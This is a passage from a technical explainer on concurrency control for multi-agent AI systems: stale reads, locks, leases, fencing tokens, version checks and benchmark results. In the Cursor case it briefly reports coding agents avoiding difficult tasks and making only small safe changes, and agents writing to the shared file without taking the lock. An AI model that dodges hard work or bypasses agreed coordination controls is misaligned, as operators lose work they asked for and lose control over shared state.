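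Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since ten tasks can run in more than 3.6 million orders. Databases instead build a graph with an arrow from one task to another whenever the first must come before the second. In the stock example, A and B each read the 100 that the other later replaced, so each would have to come before the other. The two arrows form a loop, so no order satisfies both. If a graph has no loop, the work is serializable.

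### Two agents that never write to the same object

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a case where two agents wrote to different objects and still produced a wrong result. The agents worked on a live system run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of computers called a cluster. Each service in the cluster has a deployment, a record of which program image to run and how many copies.

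A faulty update had given some deployments the wrong image, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary for a service named geo. A canary is a trial copy that receives a small share of real traffic before a wider release, and this one was supposed to use the same image as geo. The run went as follows:

1. A listed the deployments and found three with the wrong image, including geo.
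2. At 4.5 seconds, B read geo's image, which was still the wrong one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, B created the canary with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three deployments on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the wrong image. It had no running copies yet, so nothing would have raised an alarm until the next release sent customers to it. Running the agents one at a time, in either order, would have prevented this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the other three faulty deployments.

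A common precaution is to give each agent its own files to change. Lyu and colleagues point out that Claude Code's agent teams do this. It prevents lost updates, but A and B were already following it, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The fault came from what they read, because B copied an image that A was about to replace, and A worked from a list that B was about to make incomplete. Dividing up the work would prevent this only if the operator also stopped each agent from reading anything the other might change, but B's task was to copy something that A was repairing.

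A's closing check listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image, so Lyu and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that "no stronger model would act differently". Still, each agent did what its instructions asked, and an operator could not count on an agent being that suspicious. The researchers designed B's task to conflict with A's, so the case shows how the failure works but not how common it is.

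### Lost updates and stale values in agent software

Losses like this also occur in software people use, such as deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. According to an issue opened in May 2026, the user's to-do list was visible while the agent worked but disappeared when it finished. The application stores the list in a shared LangGraph field, which by default keeps only the latest value written to it. A later step sent an empty value and erased the list. Khan reproduced the bug with the project's own code, losing two to-do items, and found that both survived once the field had a rule for merging old and new values. The fix then conflicted with another component that defined the same field differently. The bug does not require two models to run at the same time, because the step that erased the list came later in the workflow.

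In Letta, a platform for agents with lasting memory, Khan found a loss that does depend on agents working at the same time. Four agents shared one block of text, and each had to add its next step to a plan. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. On average, one addition per round survived, as expected if the last writer always replaced the others' work. Letta warns of this in its documentation and advises giving each agent its own section.

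To test the detection software, Khan also ran GPT-4o agents on three workloads, with 100 sessions each:

| Workload | How the agents worked | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | A planner wrote a plan, then an executor read it | 1% |
| Triage | A reporter filed a ticket, a second agent set its priority and an engineer resolved it | 35% |
| Edit and review | An editor and a reviewer both read a document before either wrote | 100% |

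Khan's workload design determined the lowest and highest figures. The first workload runs in strict sequence, which suppresses the anomaly, and the third is designed to guarantee it. Only the 35% was not fixed in advance, and it comes from one small pipeline. None of the three figures is an estimate of how often the anomaly occurs in deployed systems.

In a second test, Khan used six scenarios that were modelled on public example programs and not designed to produce the anomaly. The anomaly appeared in 90 of 100 sessions where agents shared an editable workspace, and in none of the 500 where they did not. The comparison is partly circular, because the anomaly requires shared state by definition. But the 90% rate shows that agents following an ordinary shared-workspace pattern can run into it most of the time.

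Many of these stale values did not affect the agent's decision. Khan gave agents the old value and then the new one, and compared what they did. The reviewer changed its assessment in all 43 cases, and the engineer changed its resolution in 18 of 33. The editor, which was writing a definition that did not depend on the earlier text, did not change its decision in any of 100 cases. Counting stale reads therefore overstates the harm, especially for agents that produce new material instead of judging existing work.

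### Are coordination failures really concurrency failures?

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many failures blamed on poor coordination or communication are failures of concurrency control. In one example, a coding agent reads a file of shared functions and writes a program that calls one of them, while a second agent renames that function. Both agents do their own jobs correctly, but the program does not run. The claim covers systems whose agents share changeable state, including files and message inboxes, during long inference. Yang and colleagues accept that agents with separate inputs may fail mainly for other reasons, such as weak reasoning or planning.

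The main rival explanation is that the models are not capable enough, and that better ones will settle conflicts by themselves. Yang and colleagues reply that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the models are. They also argue that negotiating in ordinary language takes extra inference, and that nobody can audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. The conflict formula supports their claim about the number of agents if the additional agents work on the same objects. Capability still matters, because a careful agent can reread a file just before writing, which shortens the time between reading and writing, and can recognise which changes affect its plan.

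Other critics accept the problem but think existing remedies are enough. One suggestion is to use ordinary database locks and transactions, but Yang and colleagues argue that these suit work that is easy to delay or repeat, whereas inference is slow and expensive. Another is to use data structures that merge every change automatically so that all copies end up the same, but those copies can all be wrong if an agent based its change on an outdated value. Software teams also have branches and automated tests. The researchers consider these a useful start but want similar tools with clear rules that agents can rely on.

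The best evidence for the diagnosis comes from CAID, a system for coding agents, because its evaluation varied how agents share files. Agents with separate working copies and a check before merging scored 63.3%, while agents in one shared workspace scored 55.5%. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents helped only when they had separate copies.

Yang and colleagues also attribute 67.1% of failures in the Silo-Bench benchmark to concurrency, a figure they get by adding premature submissions (37.2%) to consensus failures (29.9%). *Silo-Bench* (2026) defines a premature submission as an agent answering before it has received enough information from the others, and a consensus failure as agents submitting different answers. Either could happen because no rule makes agents wait for each other, or because an agent misjudges how much information it needs. The two failures often occur in the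 same run, so the total may also count some runs twice.

In MAST, a collection of annotated failures in multi-agent systems, "inter-agent misalignment" accounts for 36.9% of failures. Yang and colleagues attribute these to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan searched the 600 of 1,242 MAST runs that the detection software could process and found no stale generation. Few of those runs had agents reading and changing shared state in the way stale generation requires. The software checked only tool calls, so it could have missed agents acting on outdated messages, which Yang and colleagues would also count. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on their explanation of the MAST figure.

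A later study offers a more direct test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, examined 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code could start parallel helpers. They found 804 instances of coordination problems:

| Type of problem | Share of instances |
|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | 33.2% |
| Starting, stopping and supervising helpers | 29.0% |
| Dividing up the work | 28.5% |
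| Passing on information | 9.3% |

Simultaneous writes alone made up 26.5%, most often because one agent overwrote another's finished work. The share of concurrency failures would rise from a third to 54% if it included helpers that stopped too early and results that arrived at the wrong time. The labels record that a problem occurred, whether or not it caused the task to fail.

Some of the other failures had little to do with shared files. One run failed because of poor planning, which locks and version checks would not have corrected. Kimi Code's main agent divided a program's commands among 20 helpers and waited for all of them to finish, allowing two hours even though the whole task had a 40-minute limit. Time ran out before it could check or combine their work, and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests.

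Yang and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks cannot distinguish failures caused by limited capability from those caused by concurrency. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same tasks twice, once in sequence and once simultaneously. If the agents succeed in sequence but fail simultaneously, the overlap caused the failure. Lyu and colleagues' cluster example makes this comparison for one pair of tasks. Comparing runs with and without helpers does not isolate the effect of overlap, because adding helpers also changes how the work is divided.

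## How locks work and how agents use them

If A holds a lock on the stock file while it reads 100 and writes 70, B has to wait, and then reads 70 and writes 50. Allowing only one agent at a time to do the protected work is called mutual exclusion. The lock has to cover the read as well as the write. If A and B both read 100 first and take the lock only to write, they write in turn, but the final stock count still leaves out one sale.

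### Shared, exclusive and advisory locks

Agents that only read cannot overwrite each other's work, so many systems offer two kinds of lock. Any number of readers can hold a shared lock together, but a writer needs an exclusive lock, which allows no other holder. On Linux, programs request either kind with the `flock` system call.

Reading under a shared lock and then exchanging it for an exclusive one is risky. According to the Linux manual's *flock(2)*, the kernel removes the old lock before it sets the new one, so another program can take the lock in between. If B changes the stock then, A writes a figure based on the old value. A should therefore take the exclusive lock before it reads.

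Readers can also block writers. Linux lets a program lock a file in either mode even if it opened the file only for reading, so the reporting agent could stop all sales by holding a lock on the stock file. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service that prevents this by requiring write permission for both kinds of lock.

Locks in Chubby and `flock` are normally advisory, so they conflict only with other requests for the same lock. A program that never requests the lock can still write to the file. An enforced lock blocks the access itself. Google decided against enforced locks because Chubby often protects data inside other services, which would have needed major changes, and because administrators sometimes have to open locked files. Burrows adds that Google's programmers already wrote checks that their code held the right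 lock. Enforcement is more valuable for agents, which are less predictable than such code because a model chooses each step and may not request the lock.

### File locks and lock files

The kernel releases a `flock` lock when the program holding it exits, even if the program crashes. This prevents abandoned locks, but it makes `flock` awkward for agents. A shell command usually runs as a new program, so a lock taken by one command is released when that command ends, before the model receives the output. But if the command starts a background program, that program inherits the lock and may hold it long after the command ends.

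A lock file lasts longer. It is a separate file that exists while somebody holds the lock. To take the lock, a program asks the operating system to create the file only if it does not already exist. The kernel does the check and the creation in one step, so if A and B both try, one of them gets an error. The holder deletes the file to release the lock. An agent can keep such a lock across many commands, but if A crashes while holding it, the file remains and B keeps waiting.

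To clear up abandoned lock files, a program has to know whether the owner is still running. The Python library filelock records the owner's process number and computer, and also its start time because operating systems reuse process numbers. According to filelock's *Concepts and design*, the library normally removes a lock file only if it can prove that the owner is no longer running. Containers make this difficult because each one numbers its own processes, so process 12 in A's container is unrelated to process 12 in B's. The library therefore treats a lock file from another container as valid. If A's container crashes and the operator replaces it, the old lock file remains until someone removes it or a time limit expires. With a time limit, another agent may take over while the owner is still working.

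### Network folders and separate sandboxes

Locks are less reliable on a network file system, where several computers use files stored on one server. Older versions of NFS, a common network file system, do not support exclusive creation. The Linux manual's *open(2)* gives a workaround that uses hard links, which are additional names for the same file. Each program creates a file with a unique name and then tries to link it to the agreed lock name. Only one link can succeed. If the server's reply is unclear, the program checks how many names its file has, and it has the lock if there are two.

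Documentation does not reliably predict how locks will behave on a particular network mount. According to the Linux manual, NFS clients have supported `flock` since kernel version 2.6.12, but filelock's developers found that it did not stop two NFS clients from holding the same lock at once when each had its own cache. The same locks worked in their tests on SMB, the file-sharing protocol that Windows uses. Linux also enforces the locks on SMB, so other programs cannot read or write a locked file. The developers tested a few configurations on a single machine, and they provide a script for checking others.

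Sandboxes on one computer can have a similar problem. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so `flock` should work between them on a local folder, according to a reply in the forum thread *Docker Volume File permission and locking*. But gVisor's *package lock* implements advisory locks inside gVisor's own kernel, so they may not extend to other sandboxes. In *F_SETLKW not supported*, a 2020 mailing-list exchange about a tool for sharing host folders with virtual machines, a reply suggests a setting that makes locks work only inside the virtual machine. With that setting, A and B could both lock the stock file and overwrite each other's changes without any error. The operator can test for this by holding the lock in A's sandbox while trying to take it in B's.

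A lock file in the shared folder avoids this problem if both sandboxes get up-to-date information about the folder. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, gVisor rechecks mounted folders against the host by default. Its faster mode is meant for folders that nothing else changes, and can cause stale reads and damaged data if another sandbox writes there.

### Replacing a file in one step

Agents can avoid half-written files without a lock. A's program writes the new stock list to a temporary file and then renames it to `stock.txt`. According to the Linux manual's *rename(2)* page, the new file replaces the old one atomically, so B opens either the complete old list or the complete new one. The temporary file has to be on the same mount as the stock file, so A can't use the sandbox's own temporary folder. On NFS, a rename can succeed but return an error if the server crashes before replying, so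 the program should check the file before retrying.

This doesn't prevent lost updates, because the later of two renames still wins.

Replacing a file can also make a `flock` lock ineffective, because the lock belongs to the file and not to its name. If A locks `stock.txt` and then replaces it, A's lock is still on the old file, so another agent can lock the new one immediately. The agents should instead lock a separate file that nobody replaces, such as `stock.txt.lock`.

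### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease is a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it, so a crashed agent cannot block the others forever. But an agent may still be working when its lease runs out. Kleppmann (2016) explains how fencing tokens make this safe. The lock service gives out a higher number with each lease, and the storage refuses requests that carry an outdated number. Suppose leases last 60 seconds and A's model takes 90 seconds to produce its next action:

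| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Highest token received by storage | Stock file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | gets token 33, reads 100 | | 33 | 100 |
| 60 s | lease expires during the model query | | 33 | 100 |
| 65 s | | gets token 34, reads 100 | 34 | 100 |
| 80 s | | writes 80 with token 34 | 34 | 80 |
| 90 s | tries to write 70 with token 33, storage refuses | | 34 | 80 |

A now needs a new lease. It gets token 35, reads 80 and writes 50, which is correct.

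If *h* is the highest token the storage has received, it accepts a request with token *t* only if *t* ≥ *h*, and then sets *h* to *t*. It must check the token and carry out the request in one indivisible step. Reads need tokens too. Suppose only writes carried them and A's model finished at 70 seconds. The storage would not have received token 34 yet, so it would accept A's write of 70. B, which read 100 at 65 seconds, would then write 80 and erase A's sale. Kleppmann therefore recommends tokens for every access under the lock.

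A cannot solve the problem by checking the time just before writing, because its program may pause between the check and the write, or the network may delay the request. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. Such delays are rare for ordinary programs, but an agent runs into the same problem whenever a model query outlasts the lease.

The harness can renew the lease while it waits for the model. But renewals show only that the harness is running, and the model may be stuck, so the operator should also limit the total time the lease can last. The token then protects the file from a write that arrives after the lease ends.

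An ordinary mounted folder cannot check tokens, so the stock file would need a small service in front of it. According to Burrows, a file server needs only an extra number in each write request and one if-statement to reject old numbers. etcd, a data store that can also manage locks, includes a demonstration that reproduces the late write and then blocks it with the same kind of check.

Not every lock needs this protection. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for efficiency, which save agents from doing the same work twice, from locks for correctness, which protect data. If an efficiency lock fails, the operator pays for some duplicate work. The lock on the stock file is for correctness, because the wholesaler may sell goods it doesn't have if that lock fails.

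### Two-phase locking and deadlock

Suppose the wholesaler keeps a second file for reserved goods, and A has to move 30 units from stock to reserved. A locks the stock file, changes 100 to 70 and releases the lock. Before A locks the reserved file, B reads both files and finds 70 in stock and none reserved, so 30 units seem to be missing. A locks each file before changing it, but B can still read a combination that would never occur if the agents worked one at a time.

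Two-phase locking prevents this. An agent may take locks as it works, but once it releases one, it may not take any more. A would have to lock both files before releasing either. If all agents follow this rule for everything they read or write, their work is serializable, because the rule orders them by when they take their last lock. If A uses a file before B in a conflicting way, A must release the file before B can lock it. A can't take any locks after that release, so it takes its last lock before B does. Every arrow in the graph of who must come first therefore points to an agent that took its last lock later, so the graph cannot contain a loop.

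Agents that lock everything they read need to lock lists too. In Lyu and colleagues' cluster example, agent A worked from a list of deployments while agent B added a new one. Locks on the existing deployments would not have stopped B, because the new one had no lock yet, so A needed a lock on the list itself.

Many databases keep exclusive locks until the whole task has succeeded or failed, so other agents cannot base their work on a change that somebody later undoes.

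Agents that hold several locks can deadlock, which means they wait for each other forever. For example, agent A has locked the stock file and is waiting for the reservations file, which agent B has locked while waiting for the stock file. According to the Linux manual, `flock` does not detect deadlock.

Agents can't deadlock if they all take locks in alphabetical order. A and B must then both lock `reservations.txt` before `stock.txt`, and an agent only ever waits for a file that comes later in the alphabet than any it holds. A deadlock needs a circle of agents, each waiting for a file that the next one holds. The file names would have to get later at every step around the circle, which is impossible because the circle ends at the file where it began.

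Agents often discover which files they need as they go. If A has locked the stock file and then finds that it needs the reservations file, it has to release its lock and start again. It could declare its files in advance, but it might guess wrongly. Databases often let deadlocks happen, then detect the circle and cancel one of the tasks. Cancelling a short transaction loses little work, but cancelling an agent's task may waste many minutes of work.

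Using fewer, larger locks makes deadlock less likely. One lock for the whole folder is simple, but a sale of one product then delays sales of all the others. A separate lock for each product lets more agents work at once, provided they can also write each product's record separately. If A and B hold locks on different products but each saves the whole stock list, one of them will still erase the other's change.

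### The limit on throughput

Suppose each task takes ten minutes, and every agent needs the same exclusive lock for four of those minutes. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the group can finish at most one task every four minutes, or 15 an hour. A single agent finishes six an hour, so adding more agents can increase output to at most 2.5 times that of one agent.

In general, if a task takes time *T* and holds the lock for time *h*, then *N* agents do at most

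min(*N*, *T*/*h*)

times as much work as one. With 20 agents in the example, each would finish a task only every 80 minutes and spend 70 of them waiting. Adding agents lengthens the queue without increasing output. Reducing the hold from four minutes to two seconds raises the limit from 2.5 to 300, so the most effective change is to keep the lock out of the periods when the model is running.

### Cursor's coding agents

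The company behind the Cursor code editor ran into this limit when it set large groups of agents to work on one software project. In the initial design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks and recorded their progress in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of "two or three". *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's fuller account, gives the figure as one to three, with most of the time spent waiting.

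By the formula, an output of two or three corresponds to holding the lock for a third to a half of each task. Cursor did not publish the holding times, so this comparison is rough. But the lock protected a list of tasks, not the code, and claiming a task should take only a moment. Lin confirms that agents held the lock for too long and sometimes forgot to release it. Some agents failed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without taking the lock. More prompting did not help. Newer models may handle locks better than the ones Cursor used, which date from around the time of GPT-5.2.

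Cursor then tried version checks, which let agents read the file freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents were still confused about coordination. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the whole project, problems that a better locking method could not fix.

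The design that worked gave agents different roles. Planners divide the project into tasks and can start other planners for parts of it. Each worker carries out one task in its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers, then reports back to the planner. This system reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour during a week-long run. Cursor changed the roles, the division of work and the sharing of files at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the locks.

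Cursor also had bottlenecks unrelated to how models handled locks. For a while, an "integrator" agent checked and merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to go through it, which slowed them down as a single lock would. Cursor removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. Requiring every commit to be error-free also held up the whole group, so Cursor accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final repair pass before release. Even with separate copies of the code, agents shared some locks inside tools such as Git.

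### Claiming tasks in the C compiler project

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Each agent ran in its own container with its own copy of the code, and the agents exchanged changes through a shared Git repository. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronization forced the second to choose another. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its claim file.

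The models still had to create and delete these claims, as Cursor's agents had to take and release their lock. But a forgotten claim blocked only one task, while a forgotten lock at Cursor blocked the list that every agent needed. An agent that found a task taken could start a different one instead of waiting. In Kleppmann's terms, the claims were efficiency locks, because they reduced duplicate work but did not protect the code. The agents' changes often conflicted, and Claude usually resolved the conflicts during merging.

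This arrangement relied on having many separate tasks. Compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so the agents all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. As a result, 16 agents achieved no more than one. More locking would have prevented the overwriting but left 15 agents waiting. Carlini instead divided the problem with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. Agents could then find and fix different bugs in different files.

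The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini did not compare claim files with other methods, and the project differed from Cursor's in its models, tasks and number of agents. The two cases suggest that dividing the work well matters more than the choice of lock, and that claims on separate tasks cause less trouble than one lock on a shared list.

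### Who should hold the lock

These cases are a good argument against leaving locks to the model. To use a lease, a model would have to keep track of the lease and when it expires, and release it even after an error, all of which ordinary software does reliably. Carlini found that Claude could not tell how much time had passed and would spend hours running tests if left alone. A harness may also drop the record of the lock when it shortens a long conversation.

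For the stock file, the operator can replace the separate read and write steps with one tool that changes the stock by a given amount. A's model calls the tool with "−30". A service behind the gateway then takes the lock, reads the current figure, checks that at least 30 units remain, writes the new figure and releases the lock. This takes milliseconds, and no model runs while the lock is held. If B sells 20 units at the same time, both changes are kept, whichever is made first, because each call specifies a change to the stock rather than its final value.

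A service outside both sandboxes should manage the lock, because A's and B's harnesses cannot coordinate through records that only one of them has. The operator should also make the stock file read-only in the agents' mounts, so that an agent cannot bypass the lock by changing the file with a shell command. filelock's developers likewise recommend a separate process to control access when some programs cannot be trusted to follow the rules, because filelock's file locks do not protect against a hostile program running under the same account.

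Some decisions depend on values that must stay the same while the model works. For example, A may have to divide scarce stock among several customers, which it can't express as a simple subtraction. The harness could then take a lease before it queries the model, renew it during the query, and release it when the task ends or reaches its time limit. Such long locks should be exceptions, and the service should check fencing tokens in case a lease expires early.

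### What locking costs

Khan compared the overhead of two kinds of protection, locks and snapshot isolation, in the three workloads described earlier, with 100 sessions for each combination. Under snapshot isolation, agents read freely and the system refuses a write if someone has changed the values it was based on.

Locking noticeably raised costs in only one workload, the triage of support tickets, where the cost per 1,000 sessions rose from $3.23 to $5.21 with GPT-4o and from $12.36 to $27.73 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan puts these increases at no more than 1.6 and 2.3 times the unprotected cost. Snapshot isolation did not clearly raise the cost of these sessions. In a smaller experiment with simulated refusals and 30 sessions per combination, token use was about 8% higher in the workload where one agent plans and another executes.

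These low costs partly reflect work that the system threw away. When an agent could not get one of Khan's locks, the system dropped its operation instead of making the agent wait. In the workload where an editor and a reviewer shared a document, both methods discarded the reviewer's result in every session, after the model had produced it. The cost stayed about the same, so the wholesaler would have paid for two pieces of work and received one. Locking removed all stale generation, but snapshot isolation left it in 3% of triage sessions because it did not check steps that only read.

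Khan tested heavier competition with GPT-4o mini, this time repeating refused work. Under snapshot isolation, the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the refusal rate, or roughly one extra generation per refusal. Agents used about 10% more tokens when 9% of their work was refused, and at a 50% refusal rate the increase would be 54%. Locking changed token use by at most 1%, but agents had to wait. Khan calculated that tasks took several times as long when 16 agents competed.

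Locking can therefore be the better choice when inference is expensive and conflicts are common. Suppose a long analysis costs $20 and other agents' changes cause half of all attempts to fail. If Khan's formula also holds for such long tasks, repeated work adds about $11 to each analysis. A waiting agent uses no tokens, so a lock would save most of that money if the delay is acceptable. But the harness has to obtain the lock before it queries the model. Khan's implementation ran the model even when the lock was unavailable, which wasted money on output it could not use.

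## Version checks, separate copies and repair

A lock makes B wait even if A ends up changing nothing. Optimistic concurrency control removes the waiting. All agents work freely, and the storage refuses a change if what it rests on has changed since the agent read it. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, described the method for databases. Each transaction has up to three phases:

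1. In the read phase, the transaction reads whatever it needs and makes its changes in private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the database compares the objects the transaction read with the objects that others have written in the meantime.
3. If there is no overlap, the write phase replaces the originals with the private copies. Otherwise the transaction starts again from the beginning.

The method is efficient when conflicts are rare. If two programs each work on one of *n* items at random, they need a lock only about once every *n* transactions. For a large database index, Kung and Robinson calculated that one insertion would force a simultaneous one to restart less than 0.07% of the time. Agents have a much longer read phase, which makes conflicts more likely and means each restart discards more work.

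### Comparing hashes before a write

Anthropic's hosted service offers this check for the documents in its memory stores, which agents share across sessions. Each document has a hash, a short fingerprint that the service calculates from the content. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a program that wants to change a document safely sends the hash of the version it read along with the new content. The service makes the change only if the stored document still has that hash. Suppose the stock figure is in such a document:

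| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100, keeps its hash | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100, keeps its hash | 100 |
| 3 | sends 70 with the hash of 100, service accepts | | 70 |
| 4 | | sends 80 with the hash of 100, service refuses | 70 |
| 5 | | reads 70, keeps its hash | 70 |
| 6 | | sends 50 with the hash of 70, service accepts | 50 |

Both sales are preserved, and neither agent has to wait. The service must compare the hashes and store the new content in one indivisible step; otherwise, another write could occur after the comparison but before the new content is stored.

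The check is optional. According to Anthropic's *Memories*, a reference page for programmers, an update without a hash always goes through, so a program that omits the hash can still erase changes made by others. The operator should therefore have the harness or a tool add the hash to every update.

The service also accepts a write with an out-of-date hash if the document already has exactly the requested content. This lets a program safely repeat a write when the first reply got lost. The exception suits text better than stock figures. Suppose A and B each sell 30 units. Both read a stock of 100, A writes 70, and B then asks to write 70 as well. The service reports success to both, although the stock should now be 40. Listing the order numbers next to the stock figure would prevent this, because the two requests would then differ.

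A hash check also misses a value that changed and then changed back. If the stock goes from 100 to 70 and returns to 100 when a customer brings the goods back, the hash is the same as before. A version number that rises with every write would be different, so the storage would refuse A's change. For a simple stock figure, the hash gives the better result, because A's calculation is still correct.

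### Who should remember the version

The safety of a version check depends on whether the harness or the model supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues tested both on the same proposed actions from three small models. No unsafe writes got through when the harness recorded the version at the time of the read, but 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model had to repeat the version in its request.

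The failures came from miscopied version numbers. Suppose a model reads version 17 of a record but puts version 18 in its request. If another program then updates the record to version 18 in a way that makes the action unsafe, the numbers match and the unsafe write goes through. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its requests, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The other two models copied the number almost perfectly, and larger models probably do too. But the harness can copy it reliably and without overhead, so there is no reason to leave it to any model. A miscopied hash is less dangerous than a miscopied number because it almost certainly matches nothing, so the storage refuses the write.

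The wording of a refusal also affects what the model does next. The researchers gave four models different messages after blocking an action that had become unsafe, and counted how often the model tried the same action again:

| What the model learned | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, plus a copy of the data that might be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version changed, plus the current data | 26.6% |
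| A condition for the action no longer holds, plus the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the current value | 1.6% |

Anthropic's error message does not include the document's current content, so a harness should read the document again and show the model the new content with the refusal. The check is still needed, because even the best message did not prevent every retry.

### Refusing harmless changes

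A version check rejects a write after any change to the document, even if the change doesn't affect the write. If A wants to sell 30 units and somebody corrects the spelling of the product's name, A has to start again. The system can instead check the condition the action depends on, such as "at least 30 units remain", at the moment of writing.

In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, version checks rejected 80% of the writes that followed a harmless change, while condition checks rejected none. The researchers chose the mix of harmless changes, so the 80% does not predict how often this happens elsewhere, but it shows that a version check can block a lot of safe work on a busy record.

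Condition checks, by contrast, cover only what somebody thought to write down. The researchers tested both methods on five dangers that the conditions did not mention, such as granting a role after its approval had expired. The condition checks let all five through, and the version checks stopped three. The other two involved changes to a different table, which neither method examined.

Adding the missing condition is not always enough. In one of these cases, an agent deleted a file while another program was adding a reference to it. The researchers extended the condition to require that no references exist, but the deletion still went through in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped, because the database checked for references before the other program finished adding one. Requiring both programs to take the same lock first made the deletion safe in all 100 trials.

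A condition works well for the stock file because the rule is short and everyone knows it. A design document or a program has too many conditions to list, so a version check is the safer default.

### Checking every file the agent has read

Suppose B writes a restocking plan based on the stock file. B reads a stock of 100, and while its model is generating the plan, A lowers the stock to 70. Nobody else has changed the plan, so a version check on the plan alone would accept B's text, which orders too few goods.

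Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, present STORM, a system that catches stale reads like this one. It gives each file a version number and records which version of each file an agent has seen. It accepts a write only if

*seen*(*g*) = *current*(*g*) for every file *g* that the agent has read.

In the example, STORM would reject B's plan because the stock file has advanced by one version since B read it. B would get the current content of the file it tried to write and a list of the other files that had changed, with their old and new version numbers. If somebody had edited the plan, B would also see which lines had changed. B can then reread the stock file and correct the plan while its reasoning is still in the conversation.

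Two agents could keep invalidating each other's work this way, so after STORM refuses an agent, it briefly reserves the target file for that agent. Kung and Robinson similarly proposed locking the whole database to let a transaction that keeps failing run once.

The rule has gaps, however:

- It covers only files the agent has read, so it does not detect a new file. In the cluster example, the object that agent A missed was new.
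- It applies only when an agent writes, so it misses steps that only read, as snapshot isolation did in Khan's tests. Kung and Robinson avoid this by validating the results of read-only queries too.
- It cannot detect changes that come after the write, such as the user rejecting A's session once B has saved the plan.
- STORM controls only its own file-editing tool. A shell command can change a file without a check, and STORM can detect this only afterwards.
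- It treats a file as a single unit, so it refuses an edit to one function because somebody changed another function in the same file.

### What STORM's results measure

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python projects with the working code removed. Agents have to write the missing code so that the projects' tests pass. In STORM, a manager agent divides the work among up to four engineer agents, who share one folder. The researchers compared this with a single agent and with engineers who each worked in a separate git worktree (a private folder with its own branch of the project). In the worktree setup, the manager merged the engineers' work at the end.

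The main score is the average share of tests passed per project. The weighted score, in brackets, is the share of all tests passed, so large projects dominate it.

| Model | Single agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 (20.7) | 63.8 (24.6) | 82.5 (46.2) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 (34.0) | 57.4 (16.7) | 70.5 (61.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 (26.8) | 44.0 (18.5) | 63.2 (32.3) |

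STORM beat separate worktrees with every model. With Qwen and DeepSeek, it scored lower than the single agent on the main score but higher on the weighted score. Much of Qwen's weighted gain came from babel, a large project where the pass rate rose from 3.6% with the single agent to 74.2% with STORM.

With only 16 projects, a single failed run can lower the main score by six points, more than STORM's shortfall with either model. For Qwen, the score on the jinja project fell from 98.8% with one agent to zero with STORM. The published cost and running time for that run are identical to those of the worktree run, so the entry may be a copying error. For DeepSeek, the score on chardet fell from 99.7% to 1.3%. The small differences in the main score are therefore weak evidence of whether STORM or a single agent is better with these models.

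Version checks also explain only part of the gain with Claude. STORM requires its engineers to put a comment above each block of code they change, giving their name and the purpose of the change. Without these comments, the main score fell from 82.5 to 70.9 and the weighted score from 46.2 to 26.6. Engineers who were only told to stay out of each other's files had a main score of 65.4. The version checks may therefore add about five points, a difference that one project could again account for. Telling other agents what a change is for seems to have helped more than refusing outdated writes.

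Raising the limit on engineers from two to eight also increased Claude's main score from 71.3 to 87.1 and the cost from $199 to $429, while the total running time stayed about the same. However, the work became harder to divide. The share of first-round tasks involving files that belonged to another engineer's task was 22% with four engineers and 35% with eight.

### Separate copies and merging

Git worktrees keep agents from disturbing each other while they work. To combine two branches, Git compares each with the version they both started from. If A changed the line for paint and B changed the line for brushes further down the stock list, Git keeps both changes. If A changed the paint line from 100 to 70 and B changed it to 80, Git reports a conflict, and someone has to work out that the correct count is 50.

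Git merges changes by comparing text, so it can also combine edits that are incompatible in meaning. If A and B both changed the line from 100 to 70 because each sold 30 units, the edits are identical and Git keeps 70, although the correct number is 40. Git may also report no conflict when one branch renames a function and another adds code that calls it by its old name. Tests run after the merge can catch these errors if they cover the affected code.

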